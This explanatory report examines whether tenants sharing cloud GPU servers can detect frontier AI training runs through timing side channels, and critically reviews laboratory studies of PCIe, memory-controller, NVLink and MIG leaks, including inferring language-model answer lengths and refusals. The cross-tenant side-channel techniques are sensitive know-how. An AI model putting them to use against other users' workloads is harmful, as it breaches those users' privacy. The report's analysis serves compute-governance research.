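# Detecting frontier AI training through side channels on shared cloud servers, and what it means for verifying how compute is used

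## Shared servers, timing measurements and training runs

Cloud companies can divide one physical server among several customers. If a server has eight graphics processors (GPUs), for example, the company can rent two to one customer and six to another. These customers, or tenants, cannot read each other's data, but they share some wiring and memory, so when one moves a lot of data, another may wait longer for its own. A tenant that keeps timing its own operations can sometimes use these delays to infer what a neighbour, meaning another tenant on the same server, is running.

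Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, is among the largest jobs anyone runs on such hardware, and someone else using the same servers might be able to detect it. A regulator or treaty inspector (the verifier) might want evidence that a company is carrying out a large training run it should have declared. A competitor might want to know about the same run for commercial reasons, and to learn what it can about the model's design. Both would start from the same measurement, so a technique good enough for the verifier would also leak information about the developer (the company training the model) to competitors. The verifier needs better evidence, because a competitor can tolerate an occasional wrong guess but a verifier who accuses a company has to be right. The verifier also has to expect that a company with something to hide will disguise its work.

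Verifiers are interested in detecting training runs because governments have begun to regulate AI by the amount of computation, or compute, that goes into a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for this approach: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, export controls can restrict who gets advanced chips, and operations, unlike "capability", can be counted. But Ansari also finds that the European, American and British arrangements have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has set up an independent technical check, so an outside measurement would be valuable if it worked.

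### The path between accelerator and host

Accelerators are chips that speed up particular computations. They include GPUs and reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. An accelerator usually has its own fast memory, but programs, input data and saved results pass through the host, which is the server's ordinary processor and main memory. The link between the accelerator and the host, called the host link, is usually PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express), which also connects storage drives and network cards. A PCIe link has up to 16 lanes. In the third generation of the standard, each lane carries 985 MB/s in each direction, so a 16-lane link carries just under 16 GB/s each way. Later generations are several times faster.

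For large transfers, the accelerator reads or writes host memory directly, without the processor copying each byte. This is called direct memory access. The data travel in packets, which the sender holds until the receiver reports enough free buffer space. When several devices send through one link, the buffers fill and packets from all of them wait.

Devices share links because processors have too few of them. In *Invisible Probe*, Tan, Wan and colleagues describe a deep-learning server with eight GPUs, four solid-state drives and a fast network card, whose processor has only three 16-lane interfaces. The manufacturer therefore adds PCIe switches, which connect several devices to one upstream link. *Affordable HPC* (2024) judges this layout effective where eight GPUs mostly exchange data with each other over separate, faster connections. It judges the layout inadequate for a cloud with many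 tenants, where the narrow upstream link delays the dispatch of jobs.

The hardware that two tenants share depends on how the provider has divided the server. They may share a single accelerator. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, compare NVIDIA's methods for sharing one. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each tenant its own compute cores, memory and cache, while Multi-Process Service does not keep the tenants' memory addresses apart, which makes it unsuitable for customers who do not trust each other. MIG's isolation does not extend beyond the chip. Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija (2025), in *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters*, point out that tenants in separate MIG partitions can still slow each other down on the PCIe path.

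Tenants with a whole accelerator each may still share a PCIe switch. Even if they don't, they can share a memory controller, the circuit that handles all reads and writes to a processor's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this case, using two GPUs that had separate PCIe ports and separate hardware for translating memory addresses but shared a memory controller. Address translation adds to the controller's traffic because the translation tables are also in main memory. In a server with two processors, each with its own controller, a provider can keep tenants apart by giving them accelerators attached to different processors.

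The remaining point of contact between the observer and the victim is the network card. In one arrangement that Tan and colleagues describe, the observer rents no accelerator and reaches the server over the network, through a card behind the same switch as the victim's GPU.

### Why one tenant's traffic delays another's

Contention is the slowdown that occurs when two users need the same shared component at the same time. Darzi and colleagues use a simple model in which n active tenants split a link of capacity B equally, so each gets B/n. The full model also allows for unequal shares and caps. The time for a request is the computing time, plus the amount of data divided by the tenant's bandwidth, plus some noise.

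Two tenants, Ana and Ben, send data in the same direction over a 16 GB/s link. Ana copies 1.6 GB at a time, which takes 0.1 seconds when the link is otherwise idle. If Ben is copying continuously, each of them gets 8 GB/s and Ana's copy takes 0.2 seconds. If Ben instead has only 0.8 GB to move and starts when Ana does, both proceed at 8 GB/s for 0.1 seconds, until Ben has finished and Ana is halfway. Her remaining 0.8 GB then takes 0.05 seconds at full speed, so her copy takes 0.15 seconds in total. The extra 0.05 seconds is the time the link needs to carry Ben's 0.8 GB at full speed. By timing her own copy, Ana can therefore estimate how much data Ben moved without seeing any of it, and by repeating the copy she can tell when he moved it.

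The delay affects only the part of a job that crosses the shared component. If Ana's job also spends 0.3 seconds computing on her own accelerator, the worst case lengthens it from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, well short of doubling. *Affordable HPC* gives 2a + b as the total time for a job with transfer time a and computing time b when its bandwidth halves.

The reverse case matters more for detecting training. Ben could run his accelerator at full load for an hour, and Ana's copies would still take 0.1 seconds each as long as his data stayed in the accelerator's own memory, so a lack of traffic on the link is poor evidence that his accelerator is idle.

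On real servers, transfers come in bursts and processor interrupts disturb the clock readings. Song and colleagues also found that, even at a fixed transfer rate, the delay at the memory controller depended heavily on how many distinct pages of memory the neighbour accessed. Darzi and colleagues offer their model as qualitative guidance only.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect that lets someone infer information about a computation. The observed party does not cooperate and may not know that anyone is measuring. In a covert channel, two programs that are not supposed to communicate cooperate to do so through a shared component, with the sender deliberately creating contention and the receiver measuring the resulting delays. The survey by Wang and Oswald gives the customary names, "trojan" for the sender and "spy" for the receiver.

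Papers often report results for both covert channels and side channels on the same hardware, but the better covert-channel results shouldn't be assumed to hold for side channels. In a covert channel, the sender can choose the strongest signal the hardware allows, keep to an agreed rhythm and begin with a known pattern so that the receiver can calibrate. A developer training a model does none of this. Near-perfect transmission between two colluding tenants proves that they share a component and that its delays are measurable. It takes a separate experiment to show whether an ordinary workload leaves a recognisable pattern in those delays.

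### From a trace to a label

Fingerprinting means matching a measured trace, a series of delays over time, to a known kind of workload. Researchers first run workloads they know and record a set of labeled traces for each. They use these to train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns go with which label and then returns the most likely label for a new trace. Tan and colleagues did this for neural networks in training. They profiled ten models beforehand, and the classifier had to assign each new trace to one of the ten.

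That is a closed-world test, meaning that every workload to be identified was among those used to build the classifier. With ten equally common candidates, blind guessing already succeeds 10% of the time. An open-world test includes workloads the classifier has never seen, so it must also be able to return "none of these". Detecting frontier training looks like an open-world problem almost by definition, since no outsider has profiled the developer's next model. The problem is a little easier if a verifier only needs workload classification, the coarser task of deciding whether a chip is doing training, inference (running a finished model) or something other than AI. The broad pattern of training might carry over from known models to unknown ones, but only a test on unseen models can show whether it does.

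A detector can score well on one measure of performance and poorly on another. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces come from training runs, and a detector flags 18 of those 20 along with 49 of the other 980.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all traces it labels correctly: 18 plus 931 out of 1,000, or 94.9%.
- **Recall** is the share of real training runs it catches: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of non-training cases it wrongly labels as training: 49 of 980, or 5%.
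- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that are right: 18 of 67, or about 27%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.41 here.

So a detector with 95% accuracy and 90% recall is wrong in nearly three alarms out of four, because only 2% of the cases in this example are training. Labelling everything as non-training would score 98% accuracy. Many published tests use far more balanced datasets, on which precision is much higher. To judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, an inspector would need the false-positive rate and some idea of how common undeclared training is.

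### What happens in a training step

Training a neural network repeats one cycle, called a step, many times. The host supplies a batch of examples. In the forward pass, accelerator chips run the batch through the model's layers and compute the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first, calculating gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) would alter the error. A large model trains on many chips, each handling part of the batch or part of the model, so the chips must exchange results. They commonly combine gradients during the backward pass. The optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters, then updates the model, and the next step begins. The system periodically saves a copy of the model to storage.

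Very little of this has to cross the host link. A million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), stored at four bytes each, take up 4 MB, which a 16 GB/s link moves in a quarter of a millisecond. Chips usually exchange large volumes of data over dedicated links inside a server and through network cards between servers. Image and video batches are much bigger than text, though, and developers short of accelerator memory sometimes keep optimizer data on the host, which sends large volumes back and forth at each step. If a training run does produce a rhythm in the shared components, an observer would naturally look for its regularity.

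Inference needs only the forward pass. A language model processes the user's prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time, without computing gradients or updating its weights, and the load rises and falls with demand. Some serving software moves part of its working data to host memory during generation, so inference can produce more traffic on the host link than training does, even though training is the bigger job. The two are also less distinct than they were, because reinforcement learning is now a standard stage of training. In that stage the model generates large numbers of answers and then learns from their scores, so part of the training run is inference.

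### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. A common estimate is that training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. By this estimate, training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

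The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* as of July 2026. The Commission can change this threshold. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total along with the main training run. Models generate synthetic data through inference, so even a perfect detector of training would miss some of the computation that the Act counts.

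The United States set its threshold ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach the model threshold in about twelve days at full theoretical speed, or about a month at 40% of that speed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A newer American order identifies frontier models by their cyber capabilities instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

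Frontier models have passed both numbers. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to about mid-2025. The first model it put above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

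A single server contributes very little to totals like these. Leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 GPUs, or roughly 3,100 servers with eight GPUs each. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 7 × 10^21 per server, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Even a neighbour that was certain one of those servers was being used for training couldn't tell whether the run exceeded the threshold without knowing how many other servers were working on the same model, and for how long.

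## Laboratory experiments on the path between host and accelerator

Four research groups have tested how much one user can learn about another from delays on the path between a host and its accelerators. Only Tan and colleagues (2021) tried to recognise a training run, by timing replies from a network card that shared a PCIe switch with a GPU. Two users shared one GPU in *LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang, 2022) and one FPGA in *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (Fang, Miao and colleagues, 2023). Song and colleagues gave each user a separate GPU, so the users shared little except the server's main memory.

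| Study | Accelerator | Shared component | What the observer tried to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti | PCIe switch | Ten small models in training, web pages, keystrokes |
| Side and colleagues | Five NVIDIA models, from desktop cards to the Tesla V100 | One GPU's PCIe link | Websites |
| Fang and colleagues | One Intel Arria 10 FPGA | The FPGA's PCIe link | Eight circuits |
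| Song and colleagues | Pairs of recent NVIDIA workstation and server GPUs | Memory controller | A language model's activity, answer lengths and refusals |

In all four experiments, the researchers ran both the observer's program and the job it observed, and they knew that the two shared hardware. An outsider on a real cloud would first have to establish that the observer's program was on the same hardware as the job.

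### Telling ten training runs apart

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, an ordinary desktop PC observed the server over a network connection. Both machines had network cards with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read a permitted area of another's memory without involving the other's processor. The PC repeatedly requested a few bytes of the server's memory and recorded how long each reply took. Replies were delayed whenever the GPU behind the same PCIe switch as the server's network card moved data. They arrived about 1.3 microseconds apart on a quiet link, and 9.6 microseconds apart when the researchers copied a very large array to the GPU and back. Bypassing the processors also removed most of the random delay that operating systems add.

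The researchers had reason to expect different models to leave different traces. They trained the models with TensorFlow software, which breaks a model down into operations such as convolution and pooling. The processor sends data to the GPU for each operation, and the amount and timing depend on the operation. A model's sequence of operations should therefore produce its own sequence of delays.

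The researchers chose ten models, ranging from logistic regression and a single-layer network to ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, two widely used image-recognition networks. Each run lasted 100 steps and used 64 images per step from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The researchers collected 1,000 traces, trained a classifier on 85% of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier's top prediction was correct for every test trace.

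Zero errors in 150 test traces puts the true error rate under these conditions below about 2%, with 95% confidence. But the task was fairly easy, because the ten models differ greatly in size and design. Running time alone would probably separate logistic regression from Inception-v3. All the traces also came from one server, and each seems to cover a complete run, including the start-up phase when TensorFlow sets up the model. Someone who rents a server next to a run that has been going for weeks would miss that phase.

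More importantly for detecting training, all ten workloads were training runs, so the classifier never had to separate training from inference, video rendering or a physics simulation. The experiment shows that small training runs can look different from each other on a PCIe switch. It does not show whether they share anything that other jobs lack, which a detector of training would need.

Tan and colleagues also tried to read a model's layers from its trace. They ran one small network with a convolution layer, a second with two other kinds of layer, and a third with all three kinds. If each layer produced a distinct pattern, the third trace should have looked like the first followed by the second. It did not, because the traffic from different layers overlapped, and the researchers could not find where one layer ended and the next began. The method could therefore match a whole trace to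 one already on file, but not work out the structure of an unfamiliar model.

They suggest a partial way around this: profiling a large number of models and looking for the one whose trace is closest to the new one. They did not try this on models, but they tried something similar on web pages. They trained a network on traces from 100 pages, then used it to compare traces from 100 new pages. Given a single reference trace of each new page, it matched a second visit correctly about 91% of the time. This is encouraging because it suggests that new candidates could be added with little extra data. But the method still needs a reference trace of whatever it is meant to recognise, and an outsider has none for an unreleased model.

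The result also depends on the network card and the GPU sharing a switch. Tan and colleagues knew the layout of their server and picked the devices accordingly. Side and colleagues, who worked on the same problem independently, think this arrangement may be very rare, since GPUs nearly always have their own direct connection to the processor. But they cite desktop processors, and the objection is much weaker for dense GPU servers, such as the eight-GPU server described earlier, where some devices have to share a connection.

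### Changing the hardware or the candidates

Side and colleagues avoided the question of layout by putting both users on the same GPU. Under NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, each virtual machine gets its own portion of the GPU's memory, but they all share one PCIe link. The researchers split a Quadro RTX 6000 into six virtual GPUs and assigned one to each of two virtual machines. They timed short transfers in one machine while the other sent data repeatedly. The timed transfers barely slowed when the other machine sent 4 KB at a time, but took nearly six times as long when it sent 512 KB at a time.

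The researchers first used this to build a covert channel, which reached 90 kilobits per second between two cooperating virtual machines. To imitate a busy cloud server, they had three more virtual machines each train a small image-recognition network on 50,000 pictures. This background noise was the only training in the study. It raised the channel's error rate from 0.9% to 3.9% on one server and from 0.3% to 4.1% on another. In a separate trial with a matrix-multiplication program that can take up 80% of the PCIe bandwidth, the error rate was 15.7%.

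Three simultaneous training runs disturbed the shared link only slightly, which fits the earlier point that most of the work in training takes place in the accelerator's own memory. This is weak evidence that training may not stand out on the host link, at least for networks of this size. The experiment was not designed to detect the training jobs, and a covert channel's error rate is only an indirect measure of traffic.

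The second half of *LockedDown* tests whether activity on the link reveals which website a user opens. Browsers use the GPU to draw pages, so opening a page sends a burst of data over the link. The researchers put a measuring program on a personal computer and visited 100 popular websites many times. They repeated this for 12 combinations of operating system, browser and GPU, with a new classifier for each. The classifiers identified the right website in 84.4% to 95.2% of test visits, compared with 1% for random guessing. With the Tor browser, which hides a user's network traffic by relaying it through other computers, accuracy was about 90% on the 64 sites that still loaded.

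Accuracy on individual websites can be far below these averages. Even in the combination with 95.2% accuracy, the classifier recognised one website on only 60% of visits. A verifier cares about one particular workload, so a high average over a hundred others would be of little use if training were among the hard ones to recognise.

Side and colleagues then tested each classifier on traces from the other 11 combinations, which the other fingerprinting studies did not do. Accuracy fell below 5% in 110 of the 132 pairings. A classifier trained on Chrome, Windows and an RTX 2080 got 95.2% on its own setup but 7.0% when only the GPU changed, to an RTX 2060. A few pairings did much better, up to 52.6%, and every pairing above 10% had the same operating system and browser. The researchers had collected the traces for different setups in different weeks, so changes to the websites or the network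 may account for part of the drop.

Tan and colleagues used one server throughout, so it is unknown whether training fingerprints are equally fragile. If they are, an observer would need reference traces from nearly the same hardware and software as the developer's, and the latest training clusters are the hardest for an outsider to copy.

Fang and colleagues tried to use one circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can design, to identify what another circuit on the same chip was doing. They ran the experiment on Intel's DevCloud, a research cloud. The first circuit repeatedly wrote to host memory and measured the bandwidth it got, while the second ran one of eight workloads: an adder, a vector adder, a signal filter, a matrix multiplier, an image convolution, an image watermarking program, a heat simulation or a random traffic generator. Matrix multiplication and convolution are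 building blocks of neural networks, but none of the eight workloads was a training run.

With 50 traces for each circuit, the best classifier was right on about 106 of 120 test traces, or 88%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With so few test traces, sampling error alone is around six percentage points either way. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. A convolutional neural network trained on the same traces was right only 26% of the time. The researchers think the simpler methods may have done better because the dataset was small.

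They also ran an open-world test, the only one in these four studies. For each circuit, they trained a classifier to distinguish it from all others, leaving some of the other circuits out of the training data but including them in the test. Accuracy fell as the number of left-out circuits rose, but it was still around 80% or higher when they produced half the traces.

The 80% accuracy is lower than a trivial classifier would have scored if the eight circuits were equally common in the test, as they were in the data the researchers collected. Seven traces in eight would then not have been the target, so a classifier that always answered "something else" would have scored 87.5%. Fang and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, without a false-positive rate or recall, so readers cannot tell how often the classifiers raised false alarms or missed their target. The target was also always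 a circuit the researchers had profiled, whereas a frontier model would be unfamiliar both as a target and as a trace. They list a further open-world version of the study as future work.

The setting was also artificial. Commercial clouds did not yet let several customers share one FPGA, so the researchers imitated sharing by running two independent circuits from their own software. The observed circuits ran continuously, and all the traces came from a single machine.

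### Two GPUs that share a memory controller

The experiments so far all involve a shared PCIe link, which a cloud provider could eliminate by giving each customer a GPU with its own connection to the processor. Song and colleagues tested what an observer can still detect without that shared link. Their main test machine was a workstation with one Intel Xeon processor and two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs. The observer's GPU repeatedly read from the observer's own area of main memory and timed the reads, while the neighbour's GPU wrote to a different area through the same memory controller.

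The delay depended mainly on how many different pages of memory the neighbour used. A page is a fixed-size block, typically 4 KB. When a GPU reads or writes host memory, the IOMMU (input/output memory management unit) translates each address and blocks access to memory that belongs to someone else. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache. If a translation is missing from the cache, it has to look it up in the translation tables, a step called a page-table walk, which takes extra reads of main memory.

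Suppose two programs each write 4 GB per second, which means visiting a million pages per second. The first rewrites the same 4 MB a thousand times a second. That area has about 1,000 pages, and if the cache can hold their translations, the IOMMU almost never has to read the page tables. The second writes through 256 MB, about 64,000 pages, before starting again, and by the time it returns to a page, the cache has replaced that page's translation. The second program might therefore cause up to a million page-table walks per second. These extra reads go through the memory controller, where they delay the observer.

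The measurements fit this account. At 4 GB per second, a neighbour that used a large area delayed the observer's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while one that used a small area did not delay them at all. The researchers measured how well two sets of readings separate using AUC, the probability that a random reading from one set is higher than a random reading from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means no overlap. Readings for large and small areas separated with an AUC of 1.000 in five independent runs. As the researchers increased the area, the delay grew and then levelled off at around 24 MB. This is expected, because once nearly every visit to a page requires a lookup, adding pages cannot increase the delay further.

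Throughput still has some effect. Song and colleagues summarise their results as

signal ≈ k × bandwidth × f(footprint),

where the footprint is the size of the area, k is a constant, and f is close to zero for very small footprints and rises to a maximum. With an area of 8 MB, each additional GB per second added about 1 nanosecond of delay. With 128 MB it added 3.8 nanoseconds. For the smallest areas, no bandwidth they tried produced a measurable signal.

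Several controls support the explanation. When the researchers switched off the IOMMU's translation on the workstation, the AUC for telling a busy neighbour from an idle one fell to 0.57, and it returned to 1.00 when they switched translation back on. Heavy computation on the neighbour's GPU had no effect if it didn't involve host memory, and neither did a flood of requests to the driver software. When the researchers replaced the neighbour's GPU with an ordinary program on the processor, the program also delayed the observer, but only when its data no longer fit in the processor's cache and it had to use main memory.

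The clearest control used a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller. A neighbour on the observer's controller added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845, while a neighbour on the other controller added only 0.3. The pattern was the same when the observer moved to the second processor. The slowdown therefore depends on the two users sharing a controller, and one of the researchers' proposed defences is based on this.

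Tiemann, Weissman and colleagues (2022) showed in *IOTLB-SC* that devices behind one IOMMU can leak information through the translation cache they share. They used an FPGA card to observe neighbouring jobs such as databases running on a GPU. Song and colleagues could rule out this leak because each GPU on their workstation had its own IOMMU and cache.

The evidence for where the contention occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. The researchers never observed page-table walks directly. Turning off the IOMMU also changes other parts of how data reach memory, and they could do it only on the workstation because they did not administer the other two machines. They also tried larger pages, which should have reduced the number of lookups, but could not confirm that the IOMMU was using them.

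The direction of the traffic matters as much as the footprint for detecting training. Only writes from the neighbour's GPU to main memory produced the strong effect. When the GPU read from main memory, the observer's delay stayed within 3 nanoseconds of the idle level for every area size. Loading training data is such a read, so an observer using this channel would largely miss the most routine traffic of a training run. Saving a copy of the model or keeping optimizer data on the host does involve writing. Song and colleagues say that large checkpoint writes might leak, but they did not measure any.

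### What the delays revealed about a language model

In the remaining experiments, the neighbours were language models running inference, that is, answering prompts. Part of each model was in main memory, as happens when a model is too big for its GPU. This suits the method because the GPU exchanged data with the host throughout each answer. On the workstation, one model read about 8 GB per second and wrote about 1 GB per second. The writes added only about 6 nanoseconds to the observer's normal reading of 872 nanoseconds. The observer could still tell when the model was generating text, with an AUC of 0.888, by averaging over half-second intervals.

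On the two-processor server the signal was stronger, and the observer could also estimate the length of each answer, because a longer answer takes longer to generate and the delays continue for longer. The researchers calibrated the relation between duration and length on one run of the model and applied it to a new run. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that ranking the answers by measured duration gave exactly the same order as ranking them by length. For five models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.95 and 0.998.

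The researchers obtained these high figures with the length of each answer fixed in advance. When the model could end its answers at any point up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. The high figures also count only the runs in which the observer could tell where one answer ended and the next began. With the three larger models, this worked in six of nine fresh processes. In the other three, the observer either missed more than half of the requests or split them into far too many pieces.

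Drift was one cause of failure. On the workstation, the observer's normal reading could move by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, several times the size of the signal. The researchers could cancel out the drift when they controlled both sides and could compare busy and idle periods back to back, but an observer who cannot pause the neighbour can't do this.

The method was also less reliable on busy servers, because it merged answers that were less than a couple of seconds apart. When the model handled two requests at a time, the observer detected only two periods of activity for 60 requests. The method also needed main memory to be under load already, so on an otherwise idle server it detected nothing until the researchers added load. When the task was only to sort answers into short, medium and long, a crude measure of the neighbour's activity worked just as well for most of the models.

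The observer could sometimes tell from the same durations that a model had refused to answer, because a refusal is often much shorter than an answer. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.955, for the smallest model on 44 prompts. For a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, two of three fresh processes gave 0.65 and 0.82, and the third failed. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were unreliable. The durations revealed no refusals by Mistral 7B, because it answered nearly all the forbidden prompts at full length.

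The refusal result is a striking breach of privacy because it reveals something about what a stranger typed. But the observer inferred it from only the length of a period of activity and prior knowledge of how the model behaves. The signal carries little more detail than that. When the researchers used a classifier to sort the neighbour's footprint into five sizes, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and it confused the three largest sizes with each other. A large footprint could equally belong to a training run, a database or a scientific simulation.

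Larger models were not always easier to observe. A 7-billion-parameter model that kept most of its weights in main memory ran so slowly that its writes were spread thinly over time, and the observer did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.53). The observer also failed to detect an unmodified production serving system.

### Known candidates and unknown runs

The high scores in the three fingerprinting studies all come from closed-world tests, with reference and test traces from the same machine. The classifier that Tan and colleagues built would label a trace from either a frontier training run or a weather forecast as one of its ten small models.

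None of the four studies included both training and other workloads in the same test, so none can give a false-positive rate for training. Only Fang and colleagues tested their classifiers on unfamiliar workloads, and the task was to detect familiar circuits. Song and colleagues come closest to observing a job without having recorded it first, because their observer can notice heavy writing to main memory whatever the cause. The observer learns only that the neighbour is busy, and can learn this only if the job writes enough to the host.

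The jobs were also unlike a frontier training run, because the observed workload in each fingerprinting test ran on a single accelerator, and so did each language model. The traffic among the thousands of chips in a frontier run might make the run easier to recognise, if it produces a regular rhythm on something the neighbour shares, or it might not pass through anything the neighbour shares. These experiments can't settle which, because none of their workloads communicated in this way.

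## Laboratory experiments on other shared parts of GPU servers

Some researchers have tested whether another user can observe the direct links that carry most of the training traffic between GPUs in a server. Others have put two users on a single GPU, either dividing it between them or letting them take turns. Results are more relevant to large training runs when the two users have to share less, because a developer who rents thousands of GPUs might have a stranger on another GPU in the same server but would have no reason to share a GPU with one.

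### Separate GPUs joined by NVLink

NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, lets a program on one GPU read and write the memory of another. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, studied it on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. Each GPU has a cache, a small and fast store for recently used data. The researchers found that data from a GPU's memory are cached on that GPU, even if the program using them runs on a different one. An observer can therefore keep data in the cache of a neighbour's GPU while running on another GPU in the server. When the neighbour's job needs the space, it displaces the observer's data, and the observer's next read takes about 950 clock cycles instead of 630.

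The observer repeats this for many parts of the cache to record which parts the neighbour uses and when. A classifier used these records to correctly identify which of six NVIDIA sample programs, including vector addition and matrix multiplication, was running in 99.91% of 7,200 test runs. The test was easy because the machine was otherwise idle and the programs use memory in very different ways.

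Dutta and colleagues also observed a small neural network learning to read handwritten digits. They varied the size of its single hidden layer, using 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The average number of reads that found the observer's data gone rose with the size of the layer, from 5,653 to 10,197. When the network went through its training data twice, both passes were visible in the trace, so repetition in a training run can show up in a neighbour's measurements. But a frontier model takes weeks or months to go through its data, so an observer would have to detect the much shorter cycle of single training steps. The researchers present this experiment as preliminary and did not test a classifier on it. Other jobs that use more memory might also have raised the count.

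Wang and Oswald expect the method to be harder to use on the H100, a GPU from 2022. Its cache holds 50 MB, compared with 4 MB on the P100, so the observer has far more to monitor. The H100's confidential-computing mode may also prevent a tenant from reaching another GPU's memory.

An observer can also time transfers over NVLink itself. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) tried this with two V100 GPUs and four molecular-dynamics programs. The delays looked different for each program, but the researchers left classification for later. In *NVBleed*, the same group (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 applications: eight molecular-dynamics simulations and ten neural networks in training, ranging from a regression model to the image-recognition networks VGG16 and ResNet-50. Each GPU processed part of every batch and then exchanged results with the others.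 Unlike in the host-link experiments, the observer was on the path that training traffic takes between GPUs.

On a DGX-1, the best F1 scores depended on how many GPUs the job used and on what the observer could read:

| GPUs used by the job | Timing only | Timing and performance counters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% |

Guessing would score about 6%. A GPU's performance counters total the data crossing each link, including other users' traffic. NVIDIA has released a driver update that can withhold these counters from ordinary users, so the timing scores are the safer guide. Each score comes from the best of three classifiers on only 180 test traces, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

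The test included both AI training and other work, which none of the host-link studies did. But F1 averaged over 18 labels doesn't show how well the classifiers separated AI training from other work. Mistaking ResNet-18 for ResNet-50 lowers the score as much as mistaking a simulation for a training run, and only the second error would matter to a verifier. All the non-AI jobs also came from one molecular-dynamics package, and the classifiers' training data included all 18 applications.

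The two users also shared GPUs, not just a link. NVLink on the DGX-1 joins GPUs in pairs, so an observer who wants to time a link has to place data on the GPUs at both ends. The eight-GPU jobs used every GPU in the server, so the observer had to share GPUs with them. Users can share GPUs this way when both have accounts on one machine or work inside one virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues say that separate virtual machines remove the timing signal, but they found on Google Cloud that the counters still leaked information.

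It is also unclear how well the method would work on newer servers. The researchers tested only the first two generations of NVLink and left testing the switches that now connect GPUs to future work. Three of them (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh) have since written in *PAGE404* (2026) that faster links make the necessary contention increasingly hard to achieve. NVIDIA told them that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink anyway.

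### GPUs divided into partitions

NVIDIA's MIG partitions have separate memory controllers and channels, as well as the separate cores and caches described earlier. An H100 can have up to seven partitions. NVIDIA says in its documentation for the H100's confidential-computing mode that cache attacks are no longer a problem.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested this on an H100. Ordinary reads and writes in one partition never displaced data from another's cache, so the cache division worked as intended. The leak came from memory barriers, which make earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. A GPU job consists of many small programs, or kernels, which the server's processor launches one after another. On the H100, every launch triggers a barrier that slows certain reads in all partitions by a percent or two.

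An observer in another partition can therefore tell when the neighbour launches kernels, though not what they compute. This timing was enough to identify which of 20 language models was answering prompts, with an F1 of 94.28% against 5% for guessing. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from one model with 1.3 billion parameters, the observer could also work out the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. This worked only when the model handled one prompt at a time.

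Training also launches kernels at every step, so it might leave a recognisable pattern, but Gu and colleagues tested inference, not training. Other jobs leave patterns too, so frequent kernel launches alone would not show that a neighbour was training a model. In a separate test, a classifier identified which of five social networks a graph-analysis program was processing, with an F1 of 98.4%.

The leak may also be largely limited to one hardware generation. The side-channel attacks worked on the H100 and the similar H200 but failed on the older A100 and A30, where kernel launches do not trigger barriers. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal.

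*PAGE404* describes a different leak, on the GH200, which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with an Arm processor. The GPU can work directly on data in main memory. If it keeps using the same block, the driver (the software that manages the GPU) moves the block into the GPU's own memory. Tenants separated by MIG still share the hardware counters that trigger these moves and the driver that carries them out. An observer that times the moves of its own data can therefore notice when another tenant is keeping the driver busy.

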